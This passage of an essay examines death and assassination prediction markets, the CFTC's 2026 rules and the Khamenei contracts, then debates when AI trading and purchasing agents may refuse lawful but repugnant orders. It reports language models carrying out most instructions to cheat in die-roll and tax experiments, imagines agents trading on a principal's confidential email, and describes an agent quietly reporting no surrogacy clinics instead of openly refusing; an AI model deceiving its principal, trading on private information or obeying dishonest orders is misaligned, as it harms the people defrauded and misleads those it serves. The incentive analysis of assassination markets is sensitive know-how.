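| a head of state dies this year | a bodyguard | 400,000 | 0.2 | $80,000 |
| a frail retired actor dies this year | the actor's nurse | 10,000 | 0.7 | $7,000 |
| national deaths exceed 3.1 million | anyone | 400,000 | 0.00001 | $4 |

The market on the head of state's death is deep, but the head of state is well protected, so the danger comes from the few people who can get past the guards. The market on the actor's death is thin, but the actor has almost no protection, and a doctor might not question the death. Most people would not kill for $7,000 or any other sum, but some people have murdered for life insurance payouts, and a few such customers on an exchange would be enough for the risk to matter.

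A bet on the national death rate is different because one killing would almost never change the result. If the final count could fall anywhere in a range of 100,000, an extra death has about one chance in 100,000 of deciding the bet. The bet still involves more deaths than those in the other rows, but it gives nobody a practical reason to harm anyone.

A killer who bets on the death wins money from the people who bet against it. Someone who buys "No" at 95 cents stands to lose the 95 cents that a "Yes" holder stands to gain. A bet that someone will survive therefore helps fund the reward for killing them, while an innocent trader who buys "Yes" raises the price and leaves less for a killer to win. In the 1990s, the engineer Jim Bell proposed exploiting this deliberately in his essay *Assassination Politics*. Many people who wanted an official dead would each put a little money into a pool,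 happy to lose it, and whoever correctly "predicted" the date of the death would collect the pool anonymously.

The incentive for holders of "No" to keep the person alive probably doesn't cancel out the incentive for holders of "Yes" to kill them. One person can commit a murder alone, but a trader who holds "No" can rarely do much to protect a stranger, and would rather let other holders pay for protection.

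### Secrets, false signals and profit

The people who know most about a planned killing are those planning it and those trying to prevent it. In its June 2026 proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, the CFTC warned that contracts on intelligence activities could pay officials with security clearances to trade on what they know, and could lead foreign intelligence services to seek those officials out. An outsider can also do harm by trading on a plot instead of reporting it. The CFTC gives the example of a private terrorism expert who discovers a plot to murder a public figure and ought to call the authorities.

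The CFTC argues that if the insiders obey the law and stay out, the price is set by people who know very little, so it is a poor forecast. If the insiders break the law, the price becomes more accurate because they are trading on secrets. Either way, the usual defence of prediction markets, that they gather useful information, is weak here. It still has some force, since outsiders can sometimes learn a lot from satellite images, flight records and official speeches without betraying anyone.

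The CFTC also fears deliberate deception. Attackers could buy "No" on their own target to make it look safe and draw guards elsewhere. Some laboratory evidence suggests that this kind of manipulation may fail. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders extra for pushing the price up. They found that prices stayed about as accurate as before because the other traders adjusted the offers they would accept. But those traders had reason to expect manipulation, and a mistake cost them a few dollars. If a police force moved its officers because of one misleading price, accurate prices later would not make up for the mistake.

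The objection to profiting from a death remains even if no trader could influence the death or had secret information about it. The CFTC wrote that it is against the public interest "to profit from the potential assassination of a human being". But profit can't be the whole explanation, because many respectable businesses profit from deaths, including undertakers and pension funds whose members die sooner than expected.

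In *What Money Can't Buy*, Michael Sandel worries about what death pools and the trade in dying people's insurance policies do to the bettor, who gains a reason to root for somebody's death. Undertakers and pension funds also gain when people die, but they at least provide those people a service, and the investor who bought Burchard's policy paid for his operation. A stranger who bets on an actor's death does nothing for the actor, and the actor's family would feel some disgust on learning of the bet.

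The usual reply is that the price can help other people. Hospitals could use a forecast of deaths from a new virus to decide how many beds to prepare, and it seems squeamish to turn that down because some forecasters made money. This reply works well for the virus but badly for the actor, since hardly anyone except the family and a few employers needs to know the odds, and they can ask a doctor.

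### The Khamenei markets

All three complaints arose together in early 2026. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's 86-year-old Supreme Leader, would be out of power by certain dates. On February 28, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, and Khamenei was killed. Iranian state media confirmed the death the next day.

Polymarket's contract was on whether Khamenei would cease to be Supreme Leader. His death met that condition, so "Yes" paid the full $1. Kalshi's contract had a similar headline, but under its rules, if Khamenei left office solely because he had died, each contract would settle at the last price before his death. Press reports put trading in Kalshi's market at around $54 million.

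Many holders of "Yes" had expected $1 and were furious. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the exchange does not list markets directly tied to death and writes its rules so that nobody profits from a death. Kalshi refunded the trading fees, but customers still brought a proposed class action, arguing that the company had not made the exception clear enough and owed them the full payout.

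The exception does more than reduce the payout. Let *a* be the probability that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and *d* the probability that he dies in office first. Under Kalshi's rule, a "Yes" pays $1 in the first case, the last price *P* in the second and nothing otherwise. A fair price therefore satisfies

*P* = *a* + *dP*, which gives *P* = *a* / (1 − *d*).

If *a* is 5% and *d* is 30%, the fair price is about 7 cents. Without the exception it would be *a* + *d*, or 35 cents. Someone who compared only the two headlines would think the same bet was selling for a fifth of the price, and an AI agent that searched for price gaps between exchanges could make that mistake very quickly.

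Under the exception, a contract worth *P* before the death settles at *P* after it, so somebody who caused the death would gain almost nothing by it, whether they held "Yes" or "No". This partly answers the first complaint. However, a killer could still push up the last price with a burst of buying, and the exchange has to establish the moment of death, which is difficult when the victims of a bombing aren't named until hours later.

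It is a worse answer to the complaint about profit. Customers who sued for the full dollar evidently believed that a killing could win their bet. If they believed this when they bought, they had hoped for the death just as much as Polymarket's customers had. A well-connected trader can also buy early, wait for news of military preparations to push up the price, and sell to somebody else before the attack, when no settlement rule yet applies.

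### US law before December 2026

In 2010, Congress added a provision known as the Special Rule to the federal statute on commodity trading. It lists terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and activity that is illegal under federal or state law, and lets the CFTC add similar activities. The CFTC may decide that a contract involving one of these is contrary to the public interest, which bars exchanges from listing it, but the statute does not ban such contracts automatically. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* explains that the first question is whether the contract is based on an event, the second is whether it involves a listed activity, and the last is whether it is against the public interest.

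The CFTC's 2011 rule went further and prohibited contracts that "involve, relate to, or reference" the listed activities, as quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*. The law firm Cahill notes that the CFTC neither defined the five activities nor required the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, and that nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute. In 2023, for example, the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, partly because it considered betting on elections to be gaming. A federal court disagreed the next year, holding that the activity must be part of the event being bet on, not the betting itself.

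In 2024, the CFTC proposed to declare every contract involving a listed activity contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026), and the replacement appeared in June. The replacement centres on the court's reading that a contract involves an activity if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles.

The CFTC illustrated the test with the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict there involves war, but a contract on how much crude oil passes through does not, even though a war would reduce the amount, because it settles on a measurement of shipping. Likewise, a contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court convicts a fraudster does not, because it settles on the court's lawful act.

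### Contracts that a killing could settle

"Assassination" usually means the murder of a prominent person for political reasons. The CFTC proposed a much broader definition that would cover any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States, reasoning that anyone who is the subject of an event contract is prominent enough. The definition did not need to cover killings inside the country, because murder already counts as unlawful activity.

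The June proposal also covered contracts like those on Khamenei, which do not mention killing but could be settled by one. The CFTC would treat such a contract as involving assassination unless its terms ruled out settlement by a killing. In its example, a contract on whether the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro is "out of office" by a certain date would involve assassination unless it paid out only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death.

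Under that approach, Polymarket's wording on Khamenei would have fallen within the Special Rule. Kalshi's is harder to classify. The CFTC asked for terms that exclude killing as a route to settlement. Kalshi's exception took away most of the reward for a killing, but the killing still ended the contract and triggered a payment at the last price. A clause that cancelled the contract and returned everyone's money would raise the same question.

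The CFTC's list of permitted routes includes natural death, so a contract on an old leader's death could remain lawful if it doesn't pay out when he is killed. That exclusion deters a bodyguard with a gun more than it deters a nurse. A holder who kills the leader has to make the murder look natural, which is easiest when the victim is old and ill. For a frail person, then, the clause that takes a contract outside the Special Rule leaves the most dangerous trader's incentive in place, unless the exchange waits for a reliable finding on the cause of death.

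The broad definition of assassination also gives odd results. Suppose one contract pays out if Iran hangs a certain prisoner by December, and another pays out if Texas executes one. The hanging would count as assassination because it is an intentional killing outside the United States. The Texas execution appears to fall under none of the listed activities because it is lawful and takes place inside the country. Most people repelled by one of these bets would be repelled by the other.

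A deeper difficulty with the proposal is deciding which contracts involve war. The CFTC treated a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants are still working as involving war, because an attack could stop them. But it treated a contract on whether oil closes above $120 a barrel as not involving war, although an attack could cause that too. The difference seems to be that a market price is a measurement further removed from the violence. It is not obvious how to classify a contract on who will be the *next* Supreme Leader. It settles on an appointment, which is lawful and peaceful, but the appointment may come about only because somebody killed the previous leader.

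### What the CFTC decided on December 4

The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rule keeps the June test, under which a contract involves a listed activity only when an occurrence in that activity determines settlement. The rule does not automatically ban such contracts, but EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases.

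The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so not before February 2027. Until then, the 2011 rule applies. The Maduro examples and the treatment of natural death come from the June proposal, and the CFTC was free to revise them. Anyone relying on them for a particular contract should check them against the explanation published with the final rule.

An exchange can certify for itself that a contract is lawful and list it. Under the new procedure, if the CFTC wants to review the contract, it must start within 10 days of the listing, send its concerns by day 15 and issue any order by day 90, unless the exchange requests or agrees to an extension. If the CFTC issues no order, the contract may stay listed. A listing therefore doesn't show that the CFTC has considered the contract and found it acceptable, since the agency may have been busy with other work.

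Contracts that pass the Special Rule must still meet the statute's other requirements. One of these bars exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. A contract on one sick person's death could fail that test regardless of its wording on natural causes.

In June, the CFTC also listed considerations in favour of allowing a contract, including the likelihood that a ban would push traders to foreign exchanges with less supervision. Khamenei's death supports that argument somewhat, since the exchange that paid in full was the one further from American regulators. But it would be a strange reason to permit a market that rewarded murder, and the CFTC evidently did not think it was enough to justify allowing contracts on assassination.

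The CFTC's reasoning about sports is closest to the incentive calculation above. Contracts on a game's final score are usually acceptable, because no single player controls the result and suspicious play shows up in the statistics. Contracts on whether a named athlete gets injured are likely to be rejected, because someone could profit by hurting the athlete and medical staff could sell confidential information. Applying the same reasoning to crime, the CFTC saw little danger in a contract on an area's crime rate over a long period, which might help insurers, but thought a contract on a specific crime could encourage someone to commit it.

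### Britain leaves more to the bookmaker

British judges considered a bet on assassination long before any American regulator did. At a dinner in Yorkshire in 1802, guests were discussing how likely someone was to murder Napoleon. Sir Mark Sykes offered to pay a guinea a day for as long as Napoleon lived, in return for 100 guineas up front. A clergyman called Gilbert accepted. Sykes paid for more than two years, then stopped, and Gilbert sued.

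In *Gilbert v Sykes* (1812), the court refused to enforce the bet. Lord Ellenborough objected that it gave Sykes a reason to want a foreign ruler murdered, and gave Gilbert a reason to want Britain's chief enemy kept alive at a time when Britain feared invasion. Nobody suggested that Sykes, a Yorkshire baronet, was likely to assassinate Napoleon, and by the calculation above his power over the event was close to zero. But the court thought the tendency of such bets was bad enough to justify not enforcing them.

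The Gambling Act 2005 governs betting in Great Britain. Its definition of betting covers bets on the likelihood of anything happening, and it has no list of forbidden subjects like the American statute's. The Act made gambling contracts enforceable, but courts can still refuse to enforce one that is unlawful for reasons unrelated to gambling, as a contract that encouraged a murder presumably would be. The Gambling Commission, which licenses bookmakers, can also cancel a bet that it considers substantially unfair.

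A licensed British bookmaker has a good deal of discretion over whether to take bets on the natural death of an elderly celebrity. An insurer has much less, because the Life Assurance Act 1774 is still in force. A £100 stake on a stranger's life may therefore be void as an insurance policy but enforceable as a bet. An agent dealing with British firms would need to know which of the two it was buying.

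### Lawful death bets, and what is still wrong with them

Many ways to gain from a death remain legal. People can insure the life of a spouse or business partner, and in most of the United States investors can buy the life insurance policies of old and sick people. The law on event contracts is less settled. The table applies the CFTC's June reasoning to five of these contracts, ignoring the separate requirement about manipulation.

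| The contract pays if | Within the Special Rule? | Main objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| someone kills a foreign leader | yes, and very likely to fail | reward for killing, secrets, profit |
| a leader leaves office, with killings excluded | no | profit, if natural death counts |
| a frail actor dies of natural causes | apparently no | reward for a disguised killing, medical secrets, profit |
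| Texas executes a prisoner by a date | apparently no | officials' secrets, profit |
| national deaths exceed a threshold | no | early access to the statistics |

An AI agent that places one of these bets will not murder anybody, and its principal very probably won't either, but the agent can sometimes see that the principal has power over the event. For example, an agent that manages a home nurse's calendar and is told to buy contracts on the death of a patient listed there has information that no exchange has. For nearly every other customer, the incentive objection is that the trade could reward a third person for causing the death. An agent that buys $50 of "No" on the actor's death increases what a killer could win by up to $50. If a thousand agents that run on the same model do the same, they increase it by up to $50,000 and turn a thin market into one where a murder might be profitable.

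Confidential information is a more immediate problem for agents, because many of them can read their principal's email. Suppose a hospital administrator's agent has a general instruction to find profitable trades. It might notice a message about a famous patient and buy contracts before the administrator has read it. CFTC rules already prohibit trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, so the trade could be illegal even if the contract was lawful to list. Human brokers face the same prohibition, but they don't usually have access to a client's inbox while they trade.

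The objection to profit applies to the principal whether a person or a program places the order. Its strength depends on why the principal wants the contract, and the Act of 1774 is still a useful guide. Suppose a theatre would lose $200,000 if its 80-year-old star died before the end of the run, and "Yes" contracts that pay $1 on the death cost 4 cents each. If the theatre buys 200,000 contracts, it pays $8,000 and roughly breaks even if the star dies. It has bought something very like insurance, and has no reason to hope for the death. If it buys a million, it pays $40,000 and comes out $760,000 ahead if the star dies.

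## Whether acting for someone else removes responsibility

Suppose the manager of that theatre tells an AI agent to buy a million contracts on the star's death, five times as many as the theatre needs to cover its loss. If anyone has a bad motive here, it is the manager. The agent places a lawful order for someone entitled to place it, and many people would say that its part in the matter ends there. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

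1. The principal may lawfully make the transaction.
2. The agent only extends the principal's reach, as a telephone would.
3. Something that only extends a person's reach should do whatever that person may lawfully do.

According to the instrument argument, the agent should make the transaction because it is acting for someone else, who bears the responsibility. The argument has considerable merit. The theatre manager has to face the star, the board and the courts, and the agent doesn't. The conclusion is also usually right. For example, an agent asked to order a steak should order it, because the customer doesn't want its views on meat.

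### How much of the argument survives

Every transaction under discussion is lawful, but that is not enough to support the argument's conclusion. A son may lawfully tell his dying father that he was a bad father, but doing so may still wrong the father, and a nurse can refuse to pass on the message. The son's legal freedom to say it does not oblige anyone to say it for him. Similarly, the American couple may lawfully hire a surrogate, but that alone does not oblige any particular broker to help them.

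The couple may have a claim on an agent they have paid for, but that claim comes from their contract with the business that deployed it and depends on what the business promised. A shopping agent that turns out to refuse half the catalogue has let its customers down. The business could avoid this by announcing the agent's limits in advance, so the couple's complaint doesn't show that the agent should have no limits.

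Whether an agent is merely its principal's tool depends on how much the principal leaves it to decide. If the manager specifies the contract, quantity and price, the agent does little more than relay the order, as a telephone would. If the manager only says "maximize profit", the agent chooses the bets, and its choices depend on how the developer trained the model and how the deploying business set it up.

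Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls that they saw on a screen, with one cent paid for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

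| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| in person | about 95% |
| by writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| by choosing example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and a dial lets them take the money without spelling out the lie.

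The 15% honesty rate among people who used the dial is less reliable than it looks, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest and a person choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking it. But random choice can't explain why honesty fell to 75% among people who wrote rules, since cheating required them to state exactly which false number the program should report. If they had treated the program as merely an extension of themselves, they would have cheated through it about as rarely as they did in person. A theatre manager who would be ashamed to type "bet on our star's death" might likewise feel comfortable telling an agent to make the most of the theatre's information.

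The remaining premise is true of a telephone partly because a telephone can't notice anything. An agent that manages a nurse's calendar can tell that the nurse is buying contracts on the death of a patient in the nurse's care. This makes the agent more like a human broker, and human brokers have long had rules to follow.

### What human agents owe their principals

American courts often consult the Restatement, a summary of the common law written by judges, lawyers and scholars. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has "a duty to comply with all lawful instructions" about the work. This sounds like the instrument argument, but another section lets the agent quit at any time by telling the principal, even if quitting breaches a contract and costs the agent money.

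A human agent who finds a lawful order repugnant can carry it out or openly resign. An agent who stays on and quietly disobeys breaches their duty, because a resignation takes effect only when the principal has notice of it. An AI agent that finds three suitable surrogacy clinics and reports that there were none does something a human agent in the same position could not lawfully do.

These rules apply to software only by analogy. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons that the agent must consent to, and a program is not a legal person. But the business that deploys the program may be the customer's agent, depending on its terms of service.

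Acting for someone else generally doesn't free a human agent from liability. An employer is liable for injuries that an employee wrongfully causes at work, but the employee is usually liable too. If a delivery driver carelessly runs somebody over, the victim can usually sue both the driver and the company.

Some trades also describe the duty to obey more narrowly than the Restatement does. Oregon Realtors, an association of estate agents, says the duty excludes unethical acts as well as illegal ones. It doesn't explain how an estate agent should recognize an unethical act that the law allows.

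### Lawyers, barristers and doctors

Lawyers have more detailed rules on this point. The model rule in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* lets a lawyer withdraw if the client "insists upon taking action that the lawyer considers repugnant". This applies even if withdrawing harms the client's interests, because withdrawal without serious harm is a separate ground. A court can order the lawyer to stay. A lawyer who does withdraw must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, handing over papers and refunding unearned fees.

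Under another of the association's rules, representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's moral views. A lawyer may still need to withdraw, because people can help with an act they don't approve of, and withdrawing avoids giving that help. An AI developer can likewise truthfully deny that it endorses everything its agents buy, but this does not show that the agents should make those purchases.

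English barristers have much less freedom. Under their "cab-rank" rule, reproduced in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023), a self-employed barrister must usually accept a case from a solicitor if it suits the barrister's experience. With some exceptions, this applies whoever the client is and whatever the barrister thinks of the client's character, cause or guilt. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, notes that the comparison with taxis is imperfect, because a passenger has to take the first cab in the line, while a client may choose any barrister. The rule protects that choice. According to *Statement by Mark Neale, the Director General of the Bar Standards Board*, the rule is meant to ensure that everyone can get legal advice.

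The classic defence of the cab rank rule comes from Thomas Erskine, who represented the radical writer Thomas Paine in 1792. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?* quotes Erskine's view that an advocate who refuses a case because of what he thinks of it "assumes the character of the Judge". According to the article, this argument holds for serious criminal trials and other cases that affect a person's liberty, but the rule may do little good elsewhere. The article adds that English barristers' own council strongly discouraged them from defending the Nazis on trial at Nuremberg.

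Of these professions' rules, the cab-rank rule comes closest to the instrument argument, but the case for it depends on the courtroom. The Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice* says that judging is for judges and juries. A barrister can leave it to them because they will do it, after hearing the other side. When an agent buys a kidney, often nobody represents the seller and nobody reviews the price. The legislature has allowed such purchases in general, but it has not examined this one. The principal also usually has less to lose than a defendant. An infertile couple looking for a surrogate may need help almost as badly, but a theatre manager who can't bet on a colleague's death loses very little.

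The rule also protects barristers, because people can't infer much about their views from clients they can't choose. The protection is weaker abroad because the rule does not cover foreign courts (Happold, 2021, *The cab rank rule*), and barristers have made headlines by taking controversial cases there. A developer whose agents carried out every lawful order would have similar protection. Once its agents refuse some orders, customers may assume that it approves of the rest, which is a reason to keep refusals few.

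Doctors, unlike barristers, commonly have a right to refuse work that conflicts with their beliefs. Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, lets them opt out of such procedures, but they must tell the patient that another doctor can help and provide enough information to find one. If the patient can't easily arrange to see another doctor, the objecting doctor must make sure that someone arranges it. This may delay the treatment but shouldn't prevent it. Some objectors find even this too much, because a doctor who believes that a procedure kills an innocent person will not feel much better about sending the patient to a colleague who performs it.

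A doctor's right to withdraw from a project doesn't include a right to stop it. In 1975, Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team developing a diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and elderly people at the drug company Ortho. The medicine contained saccharin, whose safety was in dispute, and a formula with less of it might have been ready in about three months. Ortho decided to seek permission for human trials without waiting. Pierce refused to continue, citing the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project, and she later resigned and sued.

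In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, which a professional code can sometimes express. Personal moral objections did not give the same protection, so the company could replace Pierce if she refused. One judge dissented, citing several codes of medical ethics that Pierce could have relied on. The majority's distinction suits AI agents fairly well. A customer can read a published rule before buying, much as an employer can read a professional code, but cannot foresee a moral judgment that a model makes during a purchase.

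### The parts of complicity

The doctors who object to referring patients believe that it would make them complicit, or morally responsible for contributing to someone else's wrong. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) describe an accomplice as someone who contributes, or might contribute, to a wrong that remains somebody else's. They distinguish complicity from doing wrong jointly, as a gang of robbers does, and from involvement that has no effect, such as pardoning a wrong wholly in the past.

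An agent can be complicit only in a wrong. If paying a well-informed surrogate a fair fee wrongs nobody, an agent that arranges the contract isn't complicit, however many people find the contract repugnant.

Where there is a wrong, the accomplice's share of the blame depends on several things. *On Complicity and Compromise*, the 2013 book in which Lepora and Goodin set out their theory, combines them in a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains:

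blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

An accomplice's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the main act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but bears no responsibility and deserves no blame. An accomplice may share the wrongdoer's purpose to some degree, but can deserve blame without sharing it at all.

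Consider the indebted courier in Tehran, and suppose that it is wrong to use his repayment deadline to push down the price of his kidney. A human broker does this on a family's orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, let the broker's responsibility be 0.8 and the badness and contribution 0.5 each. If the broker takes no interest in squeezing the courier, the blame is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

If the broker half shares the family's aim, the blame rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, to 0.6.

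The formula is flawed because its term for shared purpose leaves out how bad the wrong is. Someone who eagerly helps a friend park illegally could score above 1, while a reluctant but fully responsible accomplice to murder could score 0.9. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but useful, which seems fair if one treats the framework as a checklist.

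The checklist's factors for contribution include how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether it can be reversed. An agent that negotiates and signs is about as close as an intermediary can be. Reversibility depends on the transaction. A principal can often sell a contract on somebody's death an hour after buying it, but the courier cannot get his kidney back.

When a human broker pressures the courier into accepting a low price, one person makes the contribution, knows about the deadline and chooses to exploit it. With an AI agent, these can be split among several parties. The agent may be the only party with a record of the deadline, because it asked. The developer acted voluntarily and could foresee that its agents would bargain with poor people, but it has never heard of this courier. The family wanted a low price and may not know how the agent got it. Each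 has an excuse, but none of these excuses helps the courier. Lepora and Goodin's account also covers people who should have known what they were contributing to, so not knowing the details doesn't excuse a developer that could foresee the pattern.

### George and the weapons laboratory

An accomplice may admit all this and still answer that someone else would have done the same. Bernard Williams examined this reply in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health, can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will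 probably pursue it with more zeal.

Suppose this man would advance the weapons by 10 units a year and George would advance them by 6. By taking the job, George slows the work by 4 units a year and feeds his family. Utilitarianism judges acts by their results, so it implies that he should accept and, on Williams's reading, that this is obvious. It also implies that George is as responsible for the research he fails to prevent as for the research he does.

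Williams thinks that accepting the job would be wrong for George. He argues that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that a man who must drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change which action has the best outcome is reduced to serving their projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* warns against reading the story as a simple counterexample to utilitarianism, because Williams was more interested in what George should consider than in refuting the theory.

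Williams also didn't think that people should always refuse to do harm themselves. In a companion example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to release nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills the twentieth himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it.

So "another agent would do it anyway" is a bad excuse, since a hired killer with competitors could use it too, but it can be part of a good reason to take part. If the courier's family would otherwise turn to an agent that exploits his deadline and never raises aftercare, he is better off with one that stays and bargains fairly. The review of Lepora and Goodin's book mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. This reason applies only to those who do better than their replacement would, as Schindler did and George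 probably would have. An agent that would drive the same bargain as the next one can't use it.

The claim that somebody else will complete the deal anyway also needs checking. If there is a 90% chance that they will, refusing still prevents a tenth of the harm on average. George, the chemist, was deciding only for himself, but a developer's rule covers every agent built on its model, so the effect of a refusal depends on how much of the market those agents serve.

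### People refuse to cheat more often than machines do

The people Köbis and colleagues recruited as agents often did what George wanted to do. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for reporting the die rolls, once for a human agent and once for a machine. Another 975 people played the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. The machines were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When the instructions were honest, humans and machines nearly always followed them.

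The researchers repeated the experiment with a task modelled on tax evasion, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The machines carried out about 60% of them in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

Principals asked machines for hardly more cheating than they asked of people. The die-roll task showed no clear difference, and in the tax task they wanted machines to declare 83% of income and humans 85%. The larger danger was that the machines complied with requests to cheat. The three newer models still mostly did so after a general reminder about honesty and fairness. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's message, worked best, but nobody can write a separate ban for everything an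 agent might buy. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

These results are also only a partial guide to lawful but repugnant transactions. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to lie for money, including most people who do it, and in the tax task the lie cost a charity money. The American couple may see nothing wrong with surrogacy and happily tell their friends about it, so they would have no reason to use a vague instruction to avoid facing what they are doing. The results on vague goals apply better when principals are themselves uneasy about a transaction, as the theatre manager might be.

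High obedience isn't necessarily a fault when the order is lawful. A human agent who refuses to lie protects someone from fraud. A human broker who refuses to arrange surrogacy for a same-sex couple may be protecting a surrogate or may only be expressing prejudice. Replacing such brokers with obedient software would remove both the protective refusals and the prejudiced ones. Köbis and colleagues didn't test either kind, and they left differences between cultures to future research.

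### Whether an AI has a conscience to protect

Köbis and colleagues think that people refuse partly because cheating for a principal would trouble their conscience, and that this doesn't happen to machines. If that is right, the reason for letting doctors refuse doesn't extend to AI agents. Making a doctor choose between a career and a deep conviction is a serious matter. Software has no career, and if it has no convictions either, it doesn't need the exemption.

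The opposing view is stronger than it may first appear, and Williams's own account supports it. George's reluctance to work in the laboratory is a judgment that the work is wrong, and Williams did not base the case on how bad George would feel there. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains integrity in this sense as the ability to act from one's own projects and commitments instead of serving as a conduit for other people's. A model that declined the same kinds of request in many different settings, for consistent reasons, would have something resembling commitments, and it wouldn't matter much that it felt no distress. Nor would it matter that a developer had instilled those commitments, since parents and teachers instill commitments in children.

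But the commitments Williams describes give a life its meaning, and it is hard to find anything comparable in an AI agent. A developer can retrain a model to arrange contracts it now refuses, and nobody can say with confidence that the model would lose anything by it. People also change their convictions under pressure, and the question is open. For now, it seems wrong to deny a couple help with a lawful contract because of a guess that their agent has such commitments. If the guess turned out to be right, the medical rule would be sensible to follow, because an open refusal and a quick handover to another agent would cause the couple little trouble.

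Until someone can settle whether a model has a conscience, its refusal needs a justification that holds even if it has none. One possible justification is a duty to other people. A kidney seller can object to a buyer who hides the risks, and an actor can object to a bet that makes his death profitable to his nurse. These objections are equally strong whether a person or a program carries out the transaction. They don't justify refusing a transaction merely because bystanders disapprove, since it is hard to see how a stranger who dislikes surrogacy has a claim against the couple who choose it.

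The other source is the developer's own responsibility. The people who run the company have consciences and can decide not to help with certain purchases, as a printer may decline to print a lawful pamphlet. Their training affects how the agent behaves in every negotiation, so the objection that they are too far from any particular deal to be responsible for it is weaker than it would be for a knife-maker, who has no influence over a knife after selling it. A better objection is that a company with millions of customers has far more power over them than one printer has, and should be slower to act on its staff's tastes.

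If the developer has forbidden its agents to buy contracts on a named person's death, an agent that refuses to place the theatre manager's bet should say so. The manager can then complain to the developer or use a different agent. If the agent says instead that it isn't comfortable with the bet, it appeals to a conscience it may not have, and the manager can't tell who made the decision.

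## Whose moral standards should apply

If a developer publishes its ban on death bets, the theatre manager can see who made the decision, but not why the developer's standards should prevail over the manager's. Surrogacy raises the same problem across borders. Suppose Lena cannot carry a pregnancy and asks an AI agent to find a paid surrogate abroad and sign the contract. Paid surrogacy is legal in both countries. Most people in the surrogate's country accept it, but 70% of people in Lena's country think it is wrong, and Lena disagrees with them. The agent may legally sign or decline, so it needs a rule about whose standards count.

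### Pluralism, relativism, doubt and neutrality

Lena's neighbours think surrogacy turns pregnancy into a service for hire, while Lena thinks it lets a willing woman help her have a child. Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. On that view, Lena and her neighbours may both be defending real values.

The view owes much of its influence to the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), an extract from his last essay, he held that people can pursue many values but only a finite number, which he jokingly put at "74, or perhaps 122, or 26". He thought that these values are part of human nature, so someone with enough imagination can understand why another person pursues a value that they don't.

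Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. Berlin denied being a relativist, and mocked the idea that choosing between kindness and concentration camps is like choosing whether to take milk in coffee. He could understand how misinformed people became Nazis, but still thought that others had to fight them, by war if necessary. A pluralist can likewise accept that Lena's neighbours care about something of real value and still think they are mistaken about her contract. A relativist can say only that the contract is wrong by the neighbours' standards and right by Lena's.

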